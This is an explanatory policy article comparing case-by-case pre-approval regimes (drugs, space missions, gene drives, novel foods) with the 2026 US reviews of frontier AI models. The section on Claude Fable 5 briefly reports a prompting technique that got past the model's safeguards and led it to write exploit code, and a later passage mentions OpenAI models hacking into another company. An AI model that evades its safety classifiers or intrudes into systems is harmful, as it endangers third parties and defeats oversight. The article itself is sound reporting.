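# Case-by-case pre-approval of novel activities and whether it suits frontier AI deployments

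## What it means to approve activities one at a time

Prior approval means that an activity may not start until an authority permits it. Under case-by-case approval, the authority judges each activity on its own facts rather than against a standing rule for its class. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines this way, using the trial results for each drug to decide whether it can be sold. Governments also use the method, or plan to, for activities too new to have their own rules, such as new kinds of private space missions, the release of organisms that can spread a gene through a wild population, and foods with no history of human consumption. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some company heads have proposed it for the most capable AI models, and in 2026 the US government began to review some of those models individually before release.

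### Approval and its alternatives

A government that worries about an activity has several other tools. The construction of a tower shows how they differ.

| Arrangement | What must happen before the activity starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | An authority examines this activity and says yes | The city approves the plans for this tower |
| Standing rules | The firm meets rules that apply to every activity of the class | A building code fixes the load each floor must bear |
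| Notification | The firm tells the authority, which need not answer | The firm files a notice that work will begin |
| Licensing of the company | An authority approves the firm once, for all its work of that kind | The state licenses the builder |
| Liability after harm | Nothing | A court makes the firm pay if the tower falls on someone |

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage that the AI Now Institute reproduces in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, proposed requiring a government license to deploy a frontier AI model widely. This counts as case-by-case approval in the table because the license covers a particular model, whereas a banking license covers the bank as a whole. Some checks before sale are not case-by-case approval either. The EU's AI Act sets a standing rule that makers of high-risk systems must assess them against common standards before selling them. President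 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was a form of notification because it made developers report certain test results but gave officials no power to refuse permission.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation more strictly, as the power to require tests combined with the power to use the results to decide whether the firm may go on. Each power strengthens the other. The regulator can insist on how a firm runs its trials because the firm cannot sell without them, and a firm will test more if the regulator's standard is higher than its own. Most of the expense, they note, comes from the experiments rather than the final decision. Pre-market review also usually moves the burden of proof. As the AI Now Institute points out in *What Does the FDA Do*, the manufacturer must show that the product is safe, whereas otherwise the public or an enforcement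 agency would have to find the harm. But a law can instead require the authority to approve a product unless it establishes a reason to refuse.

Few industries operate under only one arrangement. A drug company needs approval for each drug, but inspectors also visit its factories, it reports side effects after launch, and patients can sue it.

### Two ways to be wrong

An authority that approves activities one at a time can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something beneficial. Writers on drug regulation call these Type I and Type II errors, and many think the FDA works much harder to avoid Type I errors. *Drug Evaluations* makes that complaint about US drug testing in general.

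Critics of the FDA attribute its tilt toward delay to which harms the public can see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* gives the example of a child who falls ill from a drug's side effects. Television reporters will find the child's doctor and grieving parents. When a child dies who would have been saved by a drug still under review, the parents usually never learn that the drug exists. The paper also quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, whose team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

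One official's story cannot establish how strong the pull is, and the systematic evidence is thin. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) looked for empirical studies of what moves the agency besides trial data and found only fifteen. Ten of those mainly measured how fast the FDA approved drugs, which is weak evidence of whether it approved the right ones. Some of the findings conflict with the simple story. A 2002 study by Carpenter found shorter reviews for diseases with wealthy patient groups and heavy press coverage. In 2016, after patients campaigned hard for eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, the FDA approved it even though its outside advisers had voted against it. People who know they are waiting for a drug can put pressure on the regulator not to delay it.

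AI may weaken the asymmetry in two ways. The victims of a wrongful approval may be harder to connect to it than the victims of a bad drug, because a hospital shut down by hackers often won't be able to tell which model, if any, helped them. A refusal, meanwhile, first hurts a large company that can publicize it. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit a release in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive announced the "bad news" himself, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The wider losses from a late model would still be hard to see. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that they could exceed those from a late drug, because one model can serve medicine, security and much of the rest of the economy at once.

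The FDA's critics add that approving a bad drug is an error that corrects itself, because complaints lead to the drug's withdrawal, while delaying a good drug produces no complaints to prompt a correction. This argument holds for products that a firm can withdraw, but not for anything that keeps spreading after release, where mistaken approval deserves more weight than the critics give it.

### When theory favors approval beforehand

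An alternative to pre-approval is to let firms act and make them pay for the harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984), an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the standard account of how to choose between liability and safety regulation. The choice depends on four things: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the full harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

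The companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the middle two into a formula. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when the firm minimizes

*x + p(x) · h*

Under liability alone, the firm pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can never pay more than its assets, *y*. So it minimizes

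*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Whenever *q* is below one or *y* is below *h*, the firm takes too little care.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm spending *x* million dollars on care has an accident probability of *e* to the power of minus *x*, and that an accident would cause $1 billion in harm. The right amount to spend is then about $6.9 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of an accident. A firm with $100 million in assets and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit acts as if the harm were $50 million, so it spends about $3.9 million and runs a 2% chance, twenty times as high.

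Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The authority does not know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard to fit the average. With the same accident curve, if one firm could do $10 million of harm and another $1,990 million, the authority would require each to spend $6.9 million on care. That is three times what the first firm should spend and about $0.7 million less than the second should. Shavell concludes that regulation beats liability if firms are likely enough to escape suit or be unable to pay, or if they pose similar enough risks. Very often the best policy combines regulation and liability, with a laxer standard than regulation alone would need.

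This model does not include case-by-case approval, because Shavell's regulator cannot tell firms apart. In an individual review, the authority commits staff for months to try to find out *h* for one applicant. If the review succeeds, the authority can require $2.3 million of the first firm and $7.6 million of the second. If it learns little, it ends up applying a uniform standard, and applicants have to wait for it. Liability costs money to administer only after harm has occurred, as Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), whereas an approving authority also has to pay to review all the harmless cases.

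Theory therefore favors prior approval when the harm would be very large or irreversible, when the actor could not pay for it or would probably never be sued, and when a review can reveal the danger in time. A case from 1937 illustrates the third condition. An American company shipped a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The case is close to ideal for prior review because one laboratory test would have exposed the poison. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving AI models much as aviation regulators approve aircraft designs, opens with this case because it led Congress to require evidence of safety before new drugs could be sold.

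AI models may be a worse fit for case-by-case approval. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some harms from AI emerge only through use in the real world, so even sophisticated checks beforehand cannot reliably predict them. If that is right, it weakens the case for approval as the only safeguard, but liability is still inadequate where the developer cannot pay.

Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, tested in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* whether developers could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each afford it, but smaller developers might not. Trout placed Anthropic in the smaller group, on revenue of about $2 billion a year, while noting that this revenue was growing fast. The worst damage an AI model could do may differ from $20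 billion, since that figure only reflects what insurers will cover. Trout also expects existing policies to exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. For accidents of ordinary size, liability should give the richest developers a reason to take care. The argument for prior approval therefore has to rest on disasters too big for any company to pay for, and on harms that no court could trace to a model.

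### Three fields that supply the comparison

*Novel space activities.* Mission authorization is government approval of what a private spacecraft will do in space, apart from its launch, re-entry and radio use, which US agencies already license. No agency clearly covers a commercial space station, the servicing of satellites in orbit or a factory on the Moon. The Office of Space Commerce, in *Space Commerce Certification*, offers a single application and a joint review by the relevant agencies, and in November 2026 it chose four companies for a pilot. The scheme is voluntary, so it is case-by-case approval without the full force of prior approval. The government wants it partly because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Companies want official approval they can plan around.

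A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit its carriers. Researchers have built gene drives in malaria mosquitoes in the laboratory. The regulator of genetically modified organisms in the country of release normally decides whether a drive may be released into the wild. Approval comes before release because a working drive could spread across borders, and nobody has a proven way to reverse its spread.

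*Novel foods.* In EU law, a novel food is one that people in the Union did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, such as insects or meat grown from cells. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the European Commission and the member states decide together whether to approve the food. In Great Britain, two food standards agencies assess the risks and ministers decide. Long use is rough evidence that an ordinary food is safe, and lawmakers wanted a substitute for that evidence when a food has no such history. Unlike a gene drive, a novel food can be withdrawn from sale if it proves harmful.

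### Frontier models and how developers release them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can leave the category when better ones appear. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and the Center for American Progress also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among frontier developers.

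A company makes such a model by running an enormous computation over text and other data to set the model's parameters, or weights. The weights are a very long list of numbers that fit in what amounts to one computer file. *Certified Safe* stresses that anyone who obtains the file has the model, without the expense of training it. A thief can therefore cause harm with a model that its developer never released.

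Deployment means making a model available for use, and it takes several forms:

- Internal use. The developer's own staff work with the model, for example to write code or do research. Outsiders may not know that it exists.
- Limited preview. The developer gives access to selected partners.
- General release. Anyone can use the model through an app or build it into other products through a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls.
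- Open weights. Anyone can download the parameters, change them and run the model on their own machines.

The forms differ most in what the developer can take back. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, or restrict it to fewer users, within hours, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In that respect a general release resembles a novel food and open weights are more like a gene drive, though a gene drive spreads by itself and a model needs people to copy it. Internal use is hard to approve because the authority may not know about it. A rule that treated all four forms as "the release" would miss the differences that matter most to an approver.

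Carpenter and Ezell list the main features of drugs and the drug industry that drug approval depends on. Each drug is a distinct molecule that the regulator can tell apart from others. The companies are few enough to watch, and they can hardly test or sell a drug in secret. The likely harms, such as liver damage, are familiar, and there are established ways to measure them. Frontier AI lacks some of these features at present, though Carpenter and Ezell think that policy or changes in the industry could supply them.

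## How the United States reviewed AI releases one by one in 2026

The US government was influencing who could use individual AI models before it had any procedure for reviewing them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Fearing that hackers would misuse it, the company kept it from the public and shared it with selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). At the time, the administration had no executive order on pre-release review.

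The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 under public agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026). The tests were voluntary and run by a civilian standards agency, and after Mythos parts of the administration wanted something stronger.

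### Executive Order 14409

By early May the White House was considering an order giving the government a formal role in vetting every new model before it reached the market, according to a New York Times report summarized in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a version that let the government see models first but not block them. The draft that emerged gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could share it with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

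The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but canceled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other industry leaders. Trump said the draft order could have hurt American competitiveness. A source told Axios that Sacks then secured a 30-day window and a voluntary framework, though others wanted a mandatory one (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, also pushed for language against licensing.

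Trump signed the narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its third section, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lays out the process:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and so become "covered frontier models".
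2. A developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage can last. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the rest.

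The section ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this section as the legal basis for a license, but the disclaimer does not ban licensing altogether. A later section preserves whatever authority other laws give federal agencies. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

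### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch and had approved its deployment, which would mean the approval lasted three days.

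Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to the administration, Anthropic failed to take the problem seriously when Amazon raised it (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Officials also asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

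On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models in a letter to Amodei. Anthropic now needed a license to give access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule also covered foreign customers there and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

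Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He apparently used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for certain transfers. The department has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Its legal basis was also uncertain because, as export-control experts pointed out to Reuters, customers use these models by remote access, which the export regulations do not control.

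The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, noted that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic thought the danger was slight. It repeated the Amazon exercise with less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position. If the comparison is accurate, the department restricted one company's product for something its rivals' products could also do.

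On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on this point in a letter of twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

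The department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. After the controls ended, Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on which further partners could have Mythos 5.

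Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised government evaluators early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff support and computing power for their tests.

The public knows much more about what Anthropic did to get its models back than about the requirements it had to meet. Lutnick's letters, as reporters describe them, contain no test that Fable 5 first failed and later passed. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have had classified evidence of a worse danger, or officials may have acted on the Amazon report before comparing Fable 5 with other models.

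### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Unlike Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the request contained no licensing language or penalties.

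A source told Axios that the government stepped in to make sure the safeguards were adequate because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results were more mixed. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on Chromium and Firefox, the flagship version, Sol, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below its "critical" danger threshold, but acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

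The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI gave the government the names of prospective customers and the government responded with feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Officials were therefore judging individual customers as well as the model. TechSpot noted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the criteria for choosing customers were unclear. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend computer systems.

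CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A source had confirmed the decision the day before. OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

Neither side explained what the review had changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). The two sides also disagreed about whether there had been a decision. OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official told Axios that "no such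 permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies." Both statements can be true only if the green light meant that officials had withdrawn a request that OpenAI had been free to ignore.

### A framework that few people have read

By mid-July the government seemed to be influencing early access beyond a single launch. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration was dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a program called Gold Eagle. Until then the companies had chosen the organizations themselves, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), an account of CNBC's story, reported that both lists now required government approval. The White House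 replied that participation was voluntary.

Executive Order 14409 had described a milder arrangement, in which developers and officials would choose the partners together. The claim that officials now had the final say in every case rests on only two anonymous sources. It is plausible, though, because Lutnick had already used that power in June, when he decided which organizations could regain access to Mythos 5.

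The administration finished the formal framework by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to read. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified. Officials took selected companies through the final text at a meeting on 4 August but did not let them scan or photograph it. A month later, people in the industry were still working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

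The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who attended those briefings and spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The framework applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and explicitly places no restriction on open models after release. It does not clearly define its main terms. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release, instead of early versions.

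That last request makes practical sense because reviewers who test an early version may learn little about the product customers will get. Further training and new safeguards can change how a model behaves. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has already set its launch plans, so any problem the reviewers find is likely to delay the release.

The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In September, sources told Axios that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

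Critics outside the administration first complained about secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). The industry's objection was more practical. Semafor reported that companies that had not attended the briefings might never volunteer for a review because they knew too little about what it involved.

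### Releases from September onward

GPT-6 Astra was the first major launch after the framework and the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI put it through the voluntary review, which Altman called a "productive process" in a public interview with Lutnick on 2 September, as Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The release began the next day. Organizations in the Daybreak program got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

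GPT-6 Astra thus appeared to reach the public with less trouble than GPT-5.6 had, even though it was more dangerous. Both sides may have learned from the June review, and Altman had predicted in July that the next one would be "much smoother". Alternatively, the wait may have moved to before the announcement, where outsiders could not see it. GPT-5.6's limited preview was public, so anyone could count the days. OpenAI might have launched GPT-6 Astra earlier without the review.

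Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is encouraging that a developer held back its own model without an authority telling it to, but one such decision does not show how OpenAI would act if a rival were about to overtake it.

Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra launched later in the autumn, but the launches alone do not show whether the government saw the models first. CAISI might once have provided that information in a public assessment. According to Tillipman, however, administration officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing on the models it tested while agencies put the executive order into effect.

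### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics with differing politics say that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who now opposes its recent decisions, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one, as Roytburg and Nolan report.

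Thierer complains that the new system may prove more burdensome than the Biden administration's. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided that Congress sets the rules and courts can review the decision. Because they want different things, their agreement on the word "licensing" is stronger evidence than a single camp's use of it would be, though it is still a judgment about how the system works in practice, not about the law.

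The administration's defense rests mostly on the law. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, and companies choose whether to submit a model and when to release it. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the September review as voluntary. This is correct as an account of the order, because a developer that skips the review breaks none of its rules.

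The defense does not apply to what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter required a license in the ordinary sense, with penalties for going ahead without one. It was unusual for prior approval because it covered only two models from one company and arrived after they had launched. Formally, it restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it stopped all use until the government relented.

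The argument over GPT-5.6 depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused a restricted launch. The Center for American Progress thinks the export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with that view, since OpenAI accepted the restricted launch two weeks after Lutnick's letter. In a separate dispute, the Defense Department had also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Other developers could see that refusing the government had serious consequences, although a court later temporarily blocked the designation.

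But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Fable controls. Tillipman adds that companies that agree to a voluntary system help write its terms, and that their cooperation is the best argument against a mandatory one. The clearest test would be a developer that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, but neither of the June cases fits. Anthropic's case comes closest to the opposite result, because the company reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 when asked and the government forced it to. But Anthropic had bad relations with the administration, so it is hard to know whether other companies would be treated the same way.

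Tillipman, a specialist in government contracting, thinks that the dispute over the order's wording misses where compulsion is likely to come from. The main AI developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more, so officials can make the review a condition of doing business with them. This needs no power to license models, and it could happen in any of three ways:

- Congress could write the condition into purchasing law. It once required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain a separate federal version, so a rule about government purchases changed what everyone else bought too.
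- The president could work through purchasing rules. After Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", the Energy Department told its contracting officers to add a clause on "unbiased AI" to contracts and treated compliance as material to a company's eligibility for award and payment.
- An agency could simply give a bidder a better score if its model has been through the review. No new law or regulation is necessary.

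The third is the least visible. Tillipman thinks such a preference is often more powerful at first than a formal requirement, because bidders adjust to it before anyone announces a mandate. Preferences can also become requirements. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies but soon became a practical requirement for selling them cloud services, and Congress eventually put it into law. The pressure can also reach a developer with no federal contract. A contractor that builds on someone else's model may face legal liability if it makes false assurances about its suppliers, so it has reason to demand that the developer meet the government's terms.

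The order offers developers little protection against this. It does not require the NSA director to wait for a company to volunteer before designating its model, and it gives companies no right they could enforce in court. A losing bidder could challenge the terms of a contract competition, but might never see the classified benchmark those terms rely on.

Tillipman's argument, published in June before the framework existed, shows that officials have the means to make the review compulsory, but not whether they will. The comparison with cloud services also has a limit. A cloud company without FedRAMP approval can still sell to everyone except the government, and an AI developer could do the same under a purchasing condition. Losing federal customers would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, but far less than having to switch off a model worldwide.

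Government purchasing puts even less pressure on developers that do not expect to sell to Washington. A source told Axios that American companies take part in the framework to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

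## Which activities need approval

Lawmakers can write a closed list of activities that need approval, which lets companies see whether they need permission but omits anything nobody had thought of. Or they can write a catch-all for activities that no existing rule covers. They usually do this when a company proposes something the government thinks it should control, but no agency has clear power to approve or reject it. American space law has had such a gap in authority for more than a decade, and a treaty makes it hard to ignore.

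### A duty to authorize and no agency to do it

When governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States, where companies were planning communications satellites, wanted to allow private activity. Article VI settled the dispute, according to a report to Congress by the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016). Private companies may operate in space, but their activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by their government, which is also internationally responsible for what they do.

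The treaty lets each country decide how to approve space activities. Britain passed a law in 1986 that created one licensing process for everything its nationals do in space, apart from their use of radio frequencies. The United States has separate licenses for separate industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio transmissions, and the Commerce Department licenses remote sensing, which mostly means taking pictures of Earth. Those licenses were enough when private spacecraft did little except relay signals and take pictures. But a robot that hops across the Moon may need permission only for its launch and its radio, and neither agency has clear authority over how it moves on the surface.

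Politicians disagree about how serious this is. The *American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2018, opens with a finding that the United States already meets its treaty obligation and needs only to correct "misperceptions of legal uncertainty". Swope (2024), in *Mission Authorization*, also doubted that the missing law was holding companies back. One American company was then waiting for permission to bring its orbiting laboratory back to Earth, but the FAA already had authority to license re-entries.

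### Ten years of attempts to fill the gap

Moon Express, an American company, ran into the gap in 2016. It wanted to land a small robot on the Moon by the end of 2017 and had raised $30 million of the $55 million it needed. Its chief executive told the news site SpacePolicyOnline that to raise the rest, the company had to show that the government would let the spacecraft fly (*Moon Express Receives USG Approval for Lunar Lander*, 2016).

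Moon Express made do with the payload review, which the FAA carries out before it licenses a launch. The agency asks whether launching the payload would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations, and it consults the Defense Department, the State Department and NASA (Coleman, *Commercial Spaceflight and Planetary Protection*, 2017). Because the review concerns the launch, it does not clearly extend to what a spacecraft does after arrival. To cover that part, the company volunteered information about its plans to other agencies. It applied for the review on 8 April and received approval on 20 July (FAA, *Moon Express Payload Review Determination*, 2016). Including the earlier discussions, the process took about seven months.

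Coleman, a senior FAA official, described the Moon Express approval as a "one time only" decision that had required intense negotiations between agencies. The FAA said it would judge later requests case by case and might need more legal authority for them, according to collectSPACE (2016). By May 2017, it had six more unconventional projects waiting, to destinations including the Moon and Mars. Moon Express had shown that a company could win approval without a new law, but the next company could not rely on that decision.

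In April 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposed a law that would bar anyone under US jurisdiction from conducting a mission without authorization from the transportation secretary. It defined a mission as the operation of any space object in outer space, but exempted missions for which an existing license was enough to satisfy the Outer Space Treaty. The new authorization was therefore a catch-all for the remaining missions. The draft did not let any agency write general rules for these new activities, because the White House thought it was too early to know what those rules should be.

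Republicans in Congress wanted the Commerce Department to do the job instead. Their 2018 bill required a Commerce certificate for any space object that an American company operated, including objects built in space. It exempted launch vehicles, activities that another treaty member had authorized, and "space stations" licensed by the FCC. Read literally, that last exemption could have excluded most of the missions the bill was supposed to cover, because the FCC uses "space station" to mean any radio station in space, and nearly every spacecraft carries a transmitter.

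The House passed the bill by voice vote in April 2018, although some Democrats still preferred the FAA (*House Passes Legislation Creating, Reforming Commercial Space Regulation*, 2018). The Senate took up its own bill. In committee, senators favored letting the FAA continue with payload reviews, but the version that passed the Senate that December did not assign the new activities to anyone (*Senate-Passed Bill Creates Bureau of Space Commerce*, 2018). The next day the House voted 239 to 137 for the Senate's bill, short of the two-thirds that the procedure required (*House Votes Down Space Frontier Act*). Some of the opposition came from a memo by Representative Peter DeFazio about a different problem, how to fit rocket launches into airspace that airliners use (*DeFazio Succeeds in Killing Space Frontier Act*). The bill that almost became law therefore did not give Commerce the job, although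 later accounts say that Congress almost did so in 2018.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commercial Space Act of 2023* (2023) again required a Commerce certificate for any space object, but this time applications would be approved automatically if the department had not decided within 60 days. In November 2023, less than an hour before a House committee met to amend the bill, the Biden administration published a rival plan that divided the work between two departments. The White House's *Section-by-Section Analysis, Authorization and Supervision of Novel Private Sector Space Activities Act* (2023) would give the Transportation Department all missions with people on board, along with any mission whose "sole purpose" is to move cargo through space. Commerce would license the remaining missions, except those that only communicated or observed Earth.

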